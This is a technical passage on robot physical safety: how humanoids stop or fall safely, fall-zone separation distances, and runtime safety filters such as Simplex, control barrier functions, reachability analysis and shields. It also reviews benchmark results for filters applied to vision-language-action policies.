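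A learned balance policy is somewhat easier to assess than a VLA. It typically works from joint positions and speeds, the robot's tilt and its last action, without camera images. Developers can also leave it unchanged while they retrain the policy that chooses tasks. But nobody can test it exhaustively either, and real floors, loads and joint wear differ from the simulation it was trained in.

Designers also have to decide how long to trust the balance program during a stop. On an arm, the safety controller usually gives a category 1 stop a deadline, then removes the torque whether or not the arm has stopped. A humanoid that missed the deadline would fall when the torque was removed. But without a deadline, a faulty balance program could keep a 129-kilogram machine stumbling among people. A deadline is the better choice, provided the controller's action at the deadline does less harm than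 suddenly removing the torque and the designers have kept people clear of a possible fall.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

A robot can't always stop upright. A running robot may have both feet off the floor, and a kicking one stands on a single leg. After the accident in Linyi, the rental company said its robot could not break off a move in time, which may have been true.

Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a stopping policy for the G1 together with two networks that predict whether it will succeed. One network estimates the probability of success from the outcomes of simulated stops. The other calculates a danger value V for each moment from the value at the next moment:

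V(now) = max(g, min(l, V(next)))

Here g is positive when the body is too low or tilts too far, and l is positive while the robot is still moving. If the robot is upright and at rest, both are zero or negative and the danger is low. If it is still moving, the danger depends on what comes next, so a fall later in the movement raises the value now. The robot attempts an upright stop only if both networks have given several favourable readings in a row. Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the joints resist motion but no longer try to hold a pose.

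In simulation, the robot started from random moments in recorded human movements and was ordered to stop, which it did successfully in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second and fell at higher speeds. This is a good result for research but far from enough for a safety function. With one stop an hour, a 3.6% failure rate would mean a fall roughly every 28 hours. Even if every attempt had succeeded, we could only conclude from the rule of three that the failure rate was below about one in 60,000 stops.

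The two networks approved 3.89% of the stops that would have ended in a fall. Of the stops they approved, 99.78% succeeded. If both figures refer to the same attempts, the networks approved only about two-thirds of the stops that would have worked, and the robot would have gone down unnecessarily in the remaining third. That may be acceptable in an empty aisle, but not when someone is standing next to the robot.

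The danger value may be more useful before anyone orders a stop. Long and colleagues simulated 59 movements, including walks, dances and fighting moves, and triggered the stop ten times per movement, near its most dangerous moment. Movements with low peak danger led to 9 failures in 510 trials, while those with high peak danger led to 45 in 50. All failures came from 14 of the movements. A governor could use such a value to forbid the riskiest movements near people, or to slow the robot while it can still stop.

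*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) takes a similar approach, training a monitor in simulation to predict whether a fixed emergency controller could still bring the robot to a safe pose. The Siemens researchers point out that such a monitor gives a probability, not a guarantee that a certifier could accept.

### Falling with less damage

When a robot can't stop upright, it may still be able to fall in a safer way. If a knee stops responding on Neura Robotics' 80-kilogram humanoid 4NE1, for example, the robot tries to recover its balance. If that fails, it collapses onto itself "like an imploding building", founder David Reger told the Wall Street Journal in a report carried by Mint. This is sensible because a robot that folds up covers less floor than one that topples at full length. However, Reger gave no measurements, and the failed knee could also keep the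 robot from folding properly.

Experiments suggest that a sudden loss of torque is the worst way for a humanoid to fall, even for the robot itself. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, of several responses, zero torque did worst on contact force, motion energy and motor load. A policy not trained for falls did worse than holding a default pose on two of these three measures. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), zero torque also produced the highest accelerations and joint forces of the methods tested on a G1 robot.

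In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a G1 to fall with less damage. One network predicts unavoidable falls, on average about 0.4 seconds before impact, and a second network then takes control of the joints. The table shows results from more than 5,000 simulated falls.

| Response during the fall | Average peak contact force | Contact with head or hands |
|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 99% |
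| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 82% |
| Damping | 3,138 N | 56% |
| Trained falling policy | 1,279 N | 0.7% |

The headline 68.3% reduction in contact force is relative to a robot that keeps trying to walk. Compared with damping, a more realistic alternative, the reduction is 59%. On a real G1, the measured peak impulse (force added up over a tenth of a second) was 22.1% lower than with damping. The method works reliably only on flat or nearly flat floors, so it doesn't cover stairs or loading docks.

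Each false alarm makes a stable robot fall. In simulation, the predictor wrongly predicted a fall in 0.06% of stable states. At 50 predictions a second, or 180,000 an hour, that would be about 108 false alarms an hour. The simulated robots were being pushed and tripped, so ordinary walking should produce far fewer, and there were no false alarms when the researchers pushed the real robot. Measuring how often the robot would fall unnecessarily in normal work would still require a long test.

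More importantly, this training protects the robot but not the people around it. The training score penalises impacts on the head and hands 2,000 times as heavily as impacts on the torso, thighs and elbows, and has no term for landing on a person. The robot learned to stretch out its arms and brace with its elbows, which protects its cameras but could injure someone kneeling beside it. A falling policy for shared spaces would need data on where people are and would sometimes have to allow more damage to the robot to protect them.

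Synapticon's *ACTILINK-JD featuring POSITRON Safety AI* describes a simpler method that acts in the motor drives. The drive connects the motor windings to each other, so a turning joint generates a current that resists the motion. The robot then sinks instead of dropping freely, and no balance program is needed. The company, which sells drives, calls this "safe guided falling" and claims certification to PL e for the function. Its submission also mentions making the robot collapse away from people, apparently by stiffening some joints and leaving others loose.

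A certificate could show that the drives reliably short-circuit the windings, but not where a particular robot lands, and Synapticon's submission gives no measured fall distances. The company's descriptions also conflict, because in its *White paper "Advanced Functional Safety for Humanoid Robots"* the same function keeps the robot upright. Short-circuited windings can't do that, because the braking torque disappears when the joint stops turning. Even so, damping at the drives is a good last resort, because it still works when the balance computer has failed.

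### Avoiding the problem with wheels

Some manufacturers mount a humanoid upper body on a wide wheeled base. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics in the base to keep the centre of mass low. "It will not fall," its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the Wall Street Journal. A robot that stays upright on its base can brake and remove power much as a factory arm does.

Qin's claim depends on how the robot moves and what it lifts. Suppose the front wheels are 0.3 metres ahead of the centre of mass, which is 0.5 metres above the floor. The robot starts to tip if it brakes harder than 9.81 × 0.3 / 0.5, or 5.9 metres per second squared. If lifting a heavy box raises the centre of mass to 0.9 metres, that limit falls to about 3.3. This is roughly the braking rate assumed in the earlier separation examples, so the governor has to slow the robot when it lifts something heavy. Within such limits, wheels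 are the safer choice on sites without stairs, unless the robot balances on two wheels.

### How far a falling robot reaches

If nobody can show that the balance controller is reliable enough, the alternative is to assume that the robot may fall and to keep people where it can't hit them. Barriers do this today. Without barriers, the separation distance has to include how far the robot could reach as it falls.

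Synapticon has proposed adding a fall-zone term, S_f, to the distance formula and wants it included in the draft standard for humanoids. Its *POSITRON Whitepaper* defines the fall zone as the area that a falling humanoid sweeps. The award submission gives S_f as "height × velocity", which can't be the full formula because the result would be in square metres per second, not metres.

As a first estimate, a robot 1.8 metres tall that topples without bending reaches 1.8 metres from its feet. With its arms above its head it reaches farther, perhaps 2.2 metres for a robot like Digit 5, which can reach shelves at that height. Legs tend to buckle, which shortens the reach, but a stumbling robot may take a few steps before it falls or throw whatever it is carrying.

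The person also keeps walking while the robot falls. At 1.6 metres per second, they cover another 2.1 metres in the 1.3 seconds before the pole-like robot lands. The table adds these amounts to the earlier example, in which the robot moved at 1 metre per second and reacted within 0.1 seconds.

| Assumption | Separation distance |
|---|---|
| The robot never falls | 1.24 m |
| It falls at full length, ignoring the person's movement during the fall | 3.04 m |
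| It falls at full length while the person keeps walking | 5.1 m |
| It folds up within 0.9 m, taking one second, while the person keeps walking | 3.7 m |

These estimates are rough. The usual distance formula doesn't rely on people to react, and although a person who sees a robot toppling will usually stop, there is no good reason to count on that when the robot weighs more than most people. In a fall at full length, Digit 5 would release about 1,100 joules, some 700 times the energy that the chest absorbed in the earlier contact example. Even if only a small part of that energy went into a person, it would far exceed the contact limits.

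The robot needs a lot of space, since a circle with a radius of 3.04 metres covers 29 square metres. Daniel Diez of Agility complained to Bloomberg, in the report carried by Claims Journal, that nobody can surround each of 150 robots with "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls", which would cover about 19 square metres if he meant feet. The circle moves with the robot, and people may enter it once the robot has sat down, so it blocks less of the warehouse than a fixed enclosure. But a busy aisle could keep the robot sitting for much of the day.

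Sitting also takes time. If Digit 5 needs two seconds to stop and sit, a person can walk 3.2 metres before it is down. The robot would have to start while an approaching person is still at least that far away. If it starts when somebody is already very close, sitting mainly protects people who stay nearby. The robot can also trap a hand or a foot as it sits, such as between its thighs and torso or underneath it.

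### Choosing a safe state

The right response depends on the situation. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues for slowing down, rerouting or pausing before a full emergency stop. Scianca (2021) gave a humanoid a set of safety behaviours, some of which don't interrupt its task. A state machine, a program with a fixed list of states and transitions, chooses which behaviour to use based on sensor readings and the current task. The following scheme is one way to apply this to a two-legged robot that carries objects.

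| Situation | Response | Held object |
|---|---|---|
| Person far away, robot working normally | Slow down or take another route | Keep it |
| Person approaching | Stop and stand | Keep it close to the body |
| Person staying nearby | Sit, then remove power | Put it down first if there is time |
| Arm pressing on a person | Back off, then stop | Keep it, unless it is trapping the person |
| Fall unavoidable | Fold up with damped joints | Lower it if possible, never throw it |
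| Balance computer failed | Damping triggered in the drives | Gripper holds without power |

Several conditions can be true at once, so the safety controller needs fixed priorities. For example, if the robot is already falling when someone is nearby, it's too late for it to sit. With four yes-or-no signals, such as "person near" and "balance lost", engineers can specify and test a response to each of the 16 combinations. As with speed limits, the policy may request only a more cautious response.

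The object a robot is holding can change which response is safest. If Digit 5 drops its maximum load of 22.7 kilograms from 1.2 metres, the load hits the floor with about 270 joules of energy. Of the 126 events in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, 11 involved dropped objects and another 8 involved instability while a person and a robot carried something together. Letting go also disturbs the robot's balance. Holding that load 40 centimetres in front of its body shifts the combined centre of mass forward by about 6 centimetres, and the shift disappears the moment the gripper opens. For most loads, the gripper should therefore stay closed through a stop, but it also needs a manual release in case it has closed on somebody's hand.

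Some tasks are dangerous to stop partway through. If a robot freezes while pouring hot water, the water keeps flowing, and if it freezes while handing over a heavy box, it may leave a person holding half the weight. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends that engineers define approved exit states for such actions and test them by withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random points during the action. For the pouring robot, the exit state would be holding the kettle upright.

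Testers who stop a robot at random moments need enough stops to find the brief periods when stopping is dangerous. If a walking robot can't stop safely during 2% of its stride, they need about 150 random stops for a 95% chance of hitting that part at least once. They then have to repeat the series for different loads, speeds and floors.

### Starting again

How the robot should resume depends on why it stopped. After pausing for someone to pass, it can continue automatically if its sensors monitor the whole area and confirm that the person has left. The light curtain in the Siemens cell can't confirm this, so the robot stays stopped until an operator has cleared the area, released any emergency stop button and confirmed the reset. The reset should permit a new start without triggering it.

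Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) output a short sequence of actions at a time. After a stop, the unused actions may no longer fit the scene, because someone may have moved the box or put a hand where it was. The robot should discard those actions, take new camera images and restart at low speed. Six of the 126 recorded events were mishaps while stopping or restarting.

After a fall, the robot should not get up until a person has checked it and the space around it. It may have damaged a joint or a sensor, and standing up takes large, fast movements close to the floor, where someone may be lying hurt.

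## How can a governor correct an action instead of stopping the robot?

A robot loses working time every time it stops, and stopping a legged robot can itself be dangerous. A safety filter avoids many stops by checking each action the policy proposes and correcting only those that would lead to an unsafe state.

The difficult part is correcting a command early enough. A command can be harmless while the robot carries it out, but half a second later leave the robot moving too fast and too close to an obstacle to stop in time. The filter therefore has to judge each command by what the robot could still do afterwards.

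### A simple controller in reserve

An early solution is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control software that is too complex to verify. Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally wanted to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and update the controllers while the machines were running. Developers who retrain a robot's policy every few weeks have much the same problem.

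In Simplex, a complex controller performs the task and may contain errors, while a simple controller, which engineers can verify completely, only keeps the machine safe. A decision module chooses which one is in control in every cycle. On a robot arm, the complex controller would be the learned policy, and the simple one might just brake all the joints.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list without adding or deleting anything, then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program has errors.

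A robot's command is harder to check than a list, because nobody can tell from the command alone whether it is right for the task. Sha's rule avoids this problem by having the decision module reject only commands that might take the machine out of the region in which the simple controller can still recover. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

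*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the term runtime assurance for Simplex and related methods that monitor an unverified controller and override it when necessary. The unverified controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

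That system's designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They did not count an intervention as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left to act, because an alert pilot would have reacted by then. One pilot suggested that a single false activation would make pilots switch the system off, just as factory staff defeat safeguards that interrupt their work. Hobbs and colleagues found that having an off switch increased pilots' trust in the system, but a learned policy must not be able to switch off its governor.

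The decision module also needs a rule for handing control back to the policy. If it does this as soon as the robot is safe again, the policy may repeat its dangerous command, and the robot jerks as control switches back and forth between the two controllers. Engineers call this chattering. A latched design prevents it by keeping the simple controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed delay or an operator's approval.

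### States from which safety can always be kept

A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish the set of all states in which nothing bad has happened yet from a smaller set within it, called the safe set, from which the controller can keep anything bad from happening.

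A safe set is control invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, at least one action within the motors' limits keeps the robot inside it. A robot that starts in the set and always takes such an action never leaves.

Suppose a robot moves straight towards a fixed obstacle and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. At speed v, it needs v²/4 metres to stop. Let h be its distance from the obstacle minus the required margin, in metres. The safe set is every combination of h and v for which v²/4 ≤ h.

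The decision module can now apply Sha's rule. It predicts the state the robot would be in one cycle after executing the policy's command. If that state is in the safe set, the robot executes the command. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common precaution of shrinking the set by the largest change possible in one time step. For a robot moving at 2 metres per second with a 10-millisecond cycle, that means switching at least 2 centimetres early.

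For a real arm, the safe set has no such simple formula. Many Simplex designs approximate it with an ellipsoid, according to *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021). The ellipsoid comes from a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that never increases while the simple controller is running. An ellipsoid usually fits the true set poorly, so the module rejects many commands from which the robot could have recovered.

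Alternatively, the module can avoid calculating the set by simulating the simple controller from the predicted state. It accepts the command if the simulated robot comes to rest without violating a limit. This works for more complicated robots and changing surroundings, but Hobbs and colleagues caution that the prediction becomes more sensitive to errors as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

### Control barrier functions

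Simplex either accepts a command or replaces it entirely. A control barrier function permits something in between. It is a function h of the robot's state that is non-negative in safe states and limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary of the safe set, where h = 0. The filter solves this problem in every cycle:

minimise |u − u_policy|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here u is the command the robot will execute, u_policy is the policy's command, and α is a function that is zero at h = 0 and grows with h. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formulation to filter the commands of vision-language-action models.

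The filter calculates h from the measured state, and how quickly h would change under the policy's command. If the condition holds, the command passes unchanged. If it doesn't, the filter looks for the closest command that satisfies it. In most robot models, dh/dt depends linearly on the command, so this search is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

Far from the boundary, α(h) is large and the robot may approach it quickly. At the boundary, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, so h can't fall. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) traces this argument to a theorem by Nagumo, which shows that it is enough to check the direction of motion on the boundary of the set.

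In the example with the fixed obstacle, suppose the filter uses α(h) = 2h, so the robot may approach at up to 2h metres per second. At h = 0.2 metres, the filter reduces a commanded speed of 1.0 metre per second to 0.4. A robot that follows the limit exactly slows down as it gets closer, and the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t). After one second the distance is 2.7 centimetres, and it never reaches zero.

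The filter only restricts motion towards the obstacle. If the policy commands 0.8 metres per second towards it and 0.6 sideways, the filter cuts the speed towards the obstacle to 0.4 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The hand moves past the obstacle at 0.72 metres per second instead of stopping in front of it.

### Why the robot also needs a braking limit

At h = 1.2 metres, the same rule allows 2.4 metres per second. But braking from that speed at 2 metres per second squared takes 1.44 metres. Even if the robot immediately brakes as hard as it can, it crosses the boundary at almost 1 metre per second, so the guarantee fails.

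The argument about the boundary was correct, but it assumed that the robot can change its speed as quickly as the rule requires. Following a limit of 2h requires a deceleration of 4h. At 1.2 metres, that is 4.8 metres per second squared, more than twice what the brakes can deliver. Hobbs and colleagues give two conditions for a valid filter. Obeying the constraint must keep the robot in the safe set, and there must always be an action within the motors' limits that satisfies it. The 2h rule meets the first condition but not the second.

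A second speed limit restores the guarantee. The robot can stop within h if its speed is at most √(2 × 2 × h), which is 2.19 metres per second when h is 1.2 metres. The filter applies the lower of the two limits.

| Distance h | Limit from 2h | Braking cap | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.89 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.00 m/s | 1.41 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 2.00 m/s | 2.00 m/s | 2.00 m/s |
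| 1.2 m | 2.40 m/s | 2.19 m/s | 2.19 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 4.00 m/s | 2.83 m/s | 2.83 m/s |

A robot that reaches 1 metre at 2 metres per second can't slow down fast enough to stay below 2h from there on, although it still stops in time. The governor therefore has to treat the braking cap as the safety limit and brake fully whenever the robot exceeds 2h. If engineers want a single limit that the robot can always follow, they can use 2h up to half a metre and √(4h − 1) beyond it. At 1.2 metres, this allows 1.95 metres per second.

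The example also assumes that the policy commands speeds. If it commands accelerations or torques, the distance h doesn't respond to the command immediately, and the filter has nothing to adjust. Engineers then need a function that includes speed, such as h − v²/4, the distance left after full braking.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

For a robot moving in a straight line, the braking cap takes one line of algebra. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the equivalent for more complicated motion. It assigns each state x a value V(x), the smallest distance to a violation that the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on:

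V(x) = the maximum, over all ways of controlling the robot, of the minimum future distance

If V is negative, a violation is unavoidable. In the example, V = h − v²/4 while the robot moves towards the obstacle. At 1.2 metres and 2.4 metres per second, V is −0.24, so the robot will overshoot by at least 24 centimetres. At the same distance and 2.19 metres per second, V is zero.

To calculate V, a computer divides the possible states into a grid and sets the value at each grid point to that state's distance from a violation. For each point, it then finds the action that leads to the highest value one time step later, and keeps the lower of that value and the point's own distance. It repeats this step until the values stop changing. The calculation can include an opponent, such as a person who always moves in the worst direction.

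While the robot is working, the filter only has to look up V. When V is well above zero, the filter lets the policy's commands through. When V is near zero, it substitutes the action that raises V fastest. Wang and colleagues note that this interferes as little as possible in principle, because V identifies the largest possible safe set. But it can cause chattering if the policy keeps steering towards the boundary. A barrier function corrects more smoothly because it starts to restrict the robot earlier.

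The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points. Wang and colleagues use a car model with five variables (two for position, plus heading, speed and turn rate), which would need 10 billion. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would need 10²⁸. Engineers can split the problem into smaller parts, simplify the model or train a neural network to approximate V, but the proof doesn't automatically extend to an approximation.

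### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter avoids the grid by planning only from the robot's current state. It accepts an action only if it can find a safe backup plan to follow that action.

In each cycle, the filter searches for a sequence of commands covering the next second or two. The first command should be as close as possible to the policy's command. Every predicted state must respect the limits, and the last one must lie in a small set of states where the robot can remain safely, such as standstill away from people. The robot executes the first command, and the filter searches again from the new state. If it finds no valid sequence, the robot carries out the rest of the previous one, which still ends safely.

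The condition on the last state is essential. Without it, a half-second plan that starts 1.2 metres from the boundary at 2.4 metres per second looks acceptable, because the robot only reaches the boundary as the plan ends, even though it can't stop by then. The condition also means that the length of the plan limits the robot's speed. A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared and must stop within one second can't exceed 2 metres per second, even in an empty hall.

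*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) omits this condition from its filter for a simulated parking car. The omission does little harm there because the simulated car can change to any permitted speed, including zero, within a tenth of a second. A real car moving at the simulation's top speed of 3 metres per second would need the condition.

Jun and Joa's filter addresses a different weakness, which is that the usual filter stays as close as it can to one manoeuvre even when the policy allows for several. In 50 trials where a wall blocked the side the policy favoured, a filter of the usual kind stopped the car safely but never parked it. Jun and Joa's filter searches for a safe path that is likely under the policy's whole mixture of manoeuvres, so it can switch to the other side. Across 100 scenarios with and without the wall, it parked the car in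 98 or 99, depending on the planning horizon, and caused no collisions.

The planning problem is a nonlinear optimisation, which is much harder to solve than a quadratic program. The solver may find a good plan nearby and miss a better one elsewhere. A missed plan makes the filter more cautious than necessary, but it isn't dangerous as long as the previous plan remains valid.

### Shields for robot arms

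Matthias Althoff, Jakob Thumm and colleagues have developed shields that verify a braking trajectory against everywhere a person could reach. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025), which Althoff and Thumm co-wrote, presents a recent version for learned policies.

The shield's planner turns each short sequence of actions from the policy into one smooth trajectory. The shield then repeats a check up to a thousand times a second. Each time, it takes the next small piece of the trajectory and adds a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to rest along the same path. It then calculates the space the arm could occupy at each instant, allowing for the motors' error in following the plan.

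For each future instant, the shield calculates everywhere a person's body parts could be. Suppose the system locates a hand to within 5 centimetres, with a delay of 50 milliseconds, and assumes a top speed of 2 metres per second. A tenth of a second from now, the hand could be up to 35 centimetres from its measured position. After the 0.3 seconds that the robot arm may need to stop, the hand could be up to 75 centimetres away.

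The check succeeds if the arm comes to rest before the two spaces can overlap. The arm then executes the next piece of its trajectory, and the shield stores the matching braking manoeuvre. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed. The proof is again step by step, since the arm continues along its trajectory only when a verified stop is available. In tasks that permit contact, the arm may still be moving when the spaces overlap, provided its kinetic energy is below the contact limit.

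This is more precise than a single separation distance, because the shield compares the positions of the arm and the person at the same instant. The arm may pass through a spot that the person's hand could only reach later. But if a person stands in the arm's path, the shield makes the arm wait and never steers it around them. Huang and colleagues point out that some tasks then can't be finished. Römer and colleagues accept this limitation because leaving the path can take a learned policy outside its training data.

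### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What engineers must know | Computing during operation | Main cause of excess caution | If no safe action is found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | A model of the motion and a valid function h | A small optimisation | A poorly chosen h or α | A separate backup has to act |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | A model and the worst disturbances | A table lookup, after a huge calculation beforehand | Worst-case disturbances, coarse grid | The action with the least overshoot |
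| Predictive safety filter | A model, all limits and a safe final state | A nonlinear optimisation | Short plans, small final set | The rest of the last valid plan |
| Braking shield | Braking behaviour and limits on human motion | Geometric checks, up to 1,000 a second | People may move in any direction at top speed | The last verified stop |

For an arm near people, the braking shield is the most practical of the four, because a fixed arm is usually safe once it stops. Barrier functions suit robots that have to keep moving past obstacles. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is best for problems with few variables, such as the speed and steering of a wheeled base. A predictive filter can handle complicated limits if it has enough computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recommends Simplex for real-time systems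 with little computing power.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards the robot in the example while h is 0.2 metres. The barrier condition lets the distance shrink by only 0.4 metres per second, so the robot has to retreat at 1.2 metres per second. If a shelf blocks its retreat, no command satisfies the condition and the optimisation has no solution. Designers can avoid this by increasing the required margin by the distance a person could walk, as in the separation formula, and accepting standstill as safe.

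A governor cannot always find an adequate correction. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm that could short-circuit a battery with the object it was carrying. One of their filters, which approximated a barrier function, found no adequate correction in 9.0% of its interventions and held the arm still instead. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for these cases. They add that once a collision is inevitable, steering back towards the safe set may not be the least damaging response.

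### What the proofs assume

All four guarantees are mathematical statements about a model. For a barrier function, the model must predict how h changes under each command. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) also requires the filtered command to vary without sudden jumps. If an unmodelled effect pushes the example robot towards the obstacle at 0.1 metres per second, the 2h rule lets it settle 5 centimetres beyond the boundary. More generally, *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, under disturbances, the robot stays only within a relaxed version of the safe set. Engineers can compensate with a margin if they know how large the disturbance can be.

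Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and predictive filters base their whole forecast on the model. If a heavy load reduces the robot's braking deceleration from 2 to 1.5 metres per second squared, a robot travelling at the limit of 2.19 metres per second needs 1.6 metres to stop, 40 centimetres more than it has. The braking shield needs a less detailed model, but it assumes that the arm stays within a fixed distance of its planned trajectory, including while braking.

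The proofs also assume that the measured state is correct, or correct to within a known error. If the true distance is 10 centimetres shorter than the measured one, the robot can stop 10 centimetres too late. Römer and colleagues allow for bounded errors and delays in measuring people's positions, but their calculation leaves out anyone the sensors miss entirely. Huang and colleagues build h from obstacles that software identifies in colour and depth images, so an obstacle it overlooks places no limit on the robot. Bad measurements can also make a filter cause an accident. The designers of the F-16 system had to ensure that a navigation fault couldn't make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

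Timing is the easiest assumption to overlook. The basic theory of barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assumes continuous control, but a real filter acts in cycles and with a delay. If the example robot starts to brake a tenth of a second late, its permitted speed at 1.2 metres falls from 2.19 to 2.0 metres per second. Predictive filters and shields plan in time steps, so they can miss a violation between two checked instants unless the designers add a margin. A nonlinear solver may also take much longer than usual on a difficult case, so the governor needs a deadline after which it follows the previous plan.

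*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that Simplex's guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module run in every control cycle. They share an operating system with the complex controller, so a crash of that system would end the protection. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that moves both components to a separate programmable chip, much like the separate safety controller on a robot.

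A small safety-rated processor may be too slow to solve a nonlinear optimisation a hundred times a second, and the solver's code would be hard to verify. But checking a result can be much easier than finding it, as in Sha's sorting example, so the policy's computer, or another fast but untrusted one, can search for a backup plan. The safety controller then only has to confirm that the plan respects the limits and ends in a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues note that even a neural network may propose the plans, because the robot keeps following the last plan that passed the check when a new one fails.

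## How well do safety filters work on today's learned policies, and what do they miss?

In the main tests of 2025 and 2026, safety filters made learned policies much less likely to hit things. Some filtered robots stayed within their limits in every trial, while others still disturbed an obstacle in more than a quarter of trials. The effect on task completion varied even more. Nearly the same filter slightly raised the completion rate in one experiment and cut it from 30% to 5% in another.

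### Obstacles in simulation

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a barrier-function filter that works with an existing VLA without retraining it. A separate vision-language model takes the instruction and a camera image and outputs the name of the one object most likely to get in the robot's way, such as a red milk carton. An object detector locates it in the image, and depth measurements supply a cloud of points on its surface. The software discards the farthest 20% of the points as likely errors, picks out the largest cluster and encloses it in the smallest possible ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and the filter keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

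To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO by adding obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. They placed the obstacles either next to the target object or directly in the arm's path, and ran π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, 50 times in each of the 32 resulting scenes. They report that AEGIS improved obstacle avoidance by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10%.

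In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) reran the public AEGIS code on the same benchmark, with a different model to name the obstacles. The collision rate fell by 53 percentage points and task success rose from 60% to 65%, so the main result holds outside the original laboratory.

A filter that guards only the gripper cannot stop the forearm from knocking over a glass, so Agarwal tested a filter with five ellipsoids that also cover the wrist and forearm. For moving obstacles, the software tracks the object in the camera image and shifts the object's ellipsoid every quarter of a second. Agarwal ran 624 trials in each of six conditions, one with a stationary obstacle and five with an obstacle moving at 5 centimetres per second. In the table, a safe completion is a finished task without a collision.

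| Filter | Fixed obstacles: collisions | Fixed obstacles: safe completions | Moving-obstacle tests: collisions | Moving-obstacle tests: safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 15.1% | 65.6% | 29.4% |
| AEGIS (gripper only) | 30.8% | 49.8% | 35.7% | 44.9% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | 27.0% | 51.7% | 27.3% | 50.4% |

The benchmark counts a collision whenever the obstacle shifts by more than a millimetre, which makes the filters look worse than they are. If we count only trials in which the robot touched the obstacle, the collision rate in the moving-obstacle tests is 54% without a filter and 13% with the five ellipsoids.

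Better cameras would remove only some of the remaining collisions. When Agarwal gave the filter the exact shape and motion of an obstacle that moved 30 centimetres, collisions still occurred in 18% of trials, compared with 22% when the filter used camera images. The filter does not protect the elbow and upper arm, predicts the motion of the wrist and forearm only approximately, and acts 20 times a second instead of continuously.

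Agarwal also tried the filter on a small real arm, an SO-101, running each of four placement tasks four times with the filter and four times without it. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of the 16 filtered trials and 11 of the 16 unfiltered ones. It finished the task in 11 filtered trials and 13 unfiltered ones. If the filter had no effect, a difference in contacts at least this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. But the true contact rate with the filter could plausibly be between 4% and 46%.

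Protection also varies widely between scenes, which averages obscure. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports that AEGIS avoided collisions in 32% to 100% of trials across the eight SafeLIBERO scenes that test handling of different objects. In the scene with the lowest rate, the robot completed 92% of its tasks, so it must often have finished the task after hitting the obstacle.

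The same list helps explain why a filter can raise task success. A collision can spoil a task, for example by pushing the target out of reach, so preventing the collision can save the task. In one scene, adding the filter raised the policy's success rate from 0% to 74%.

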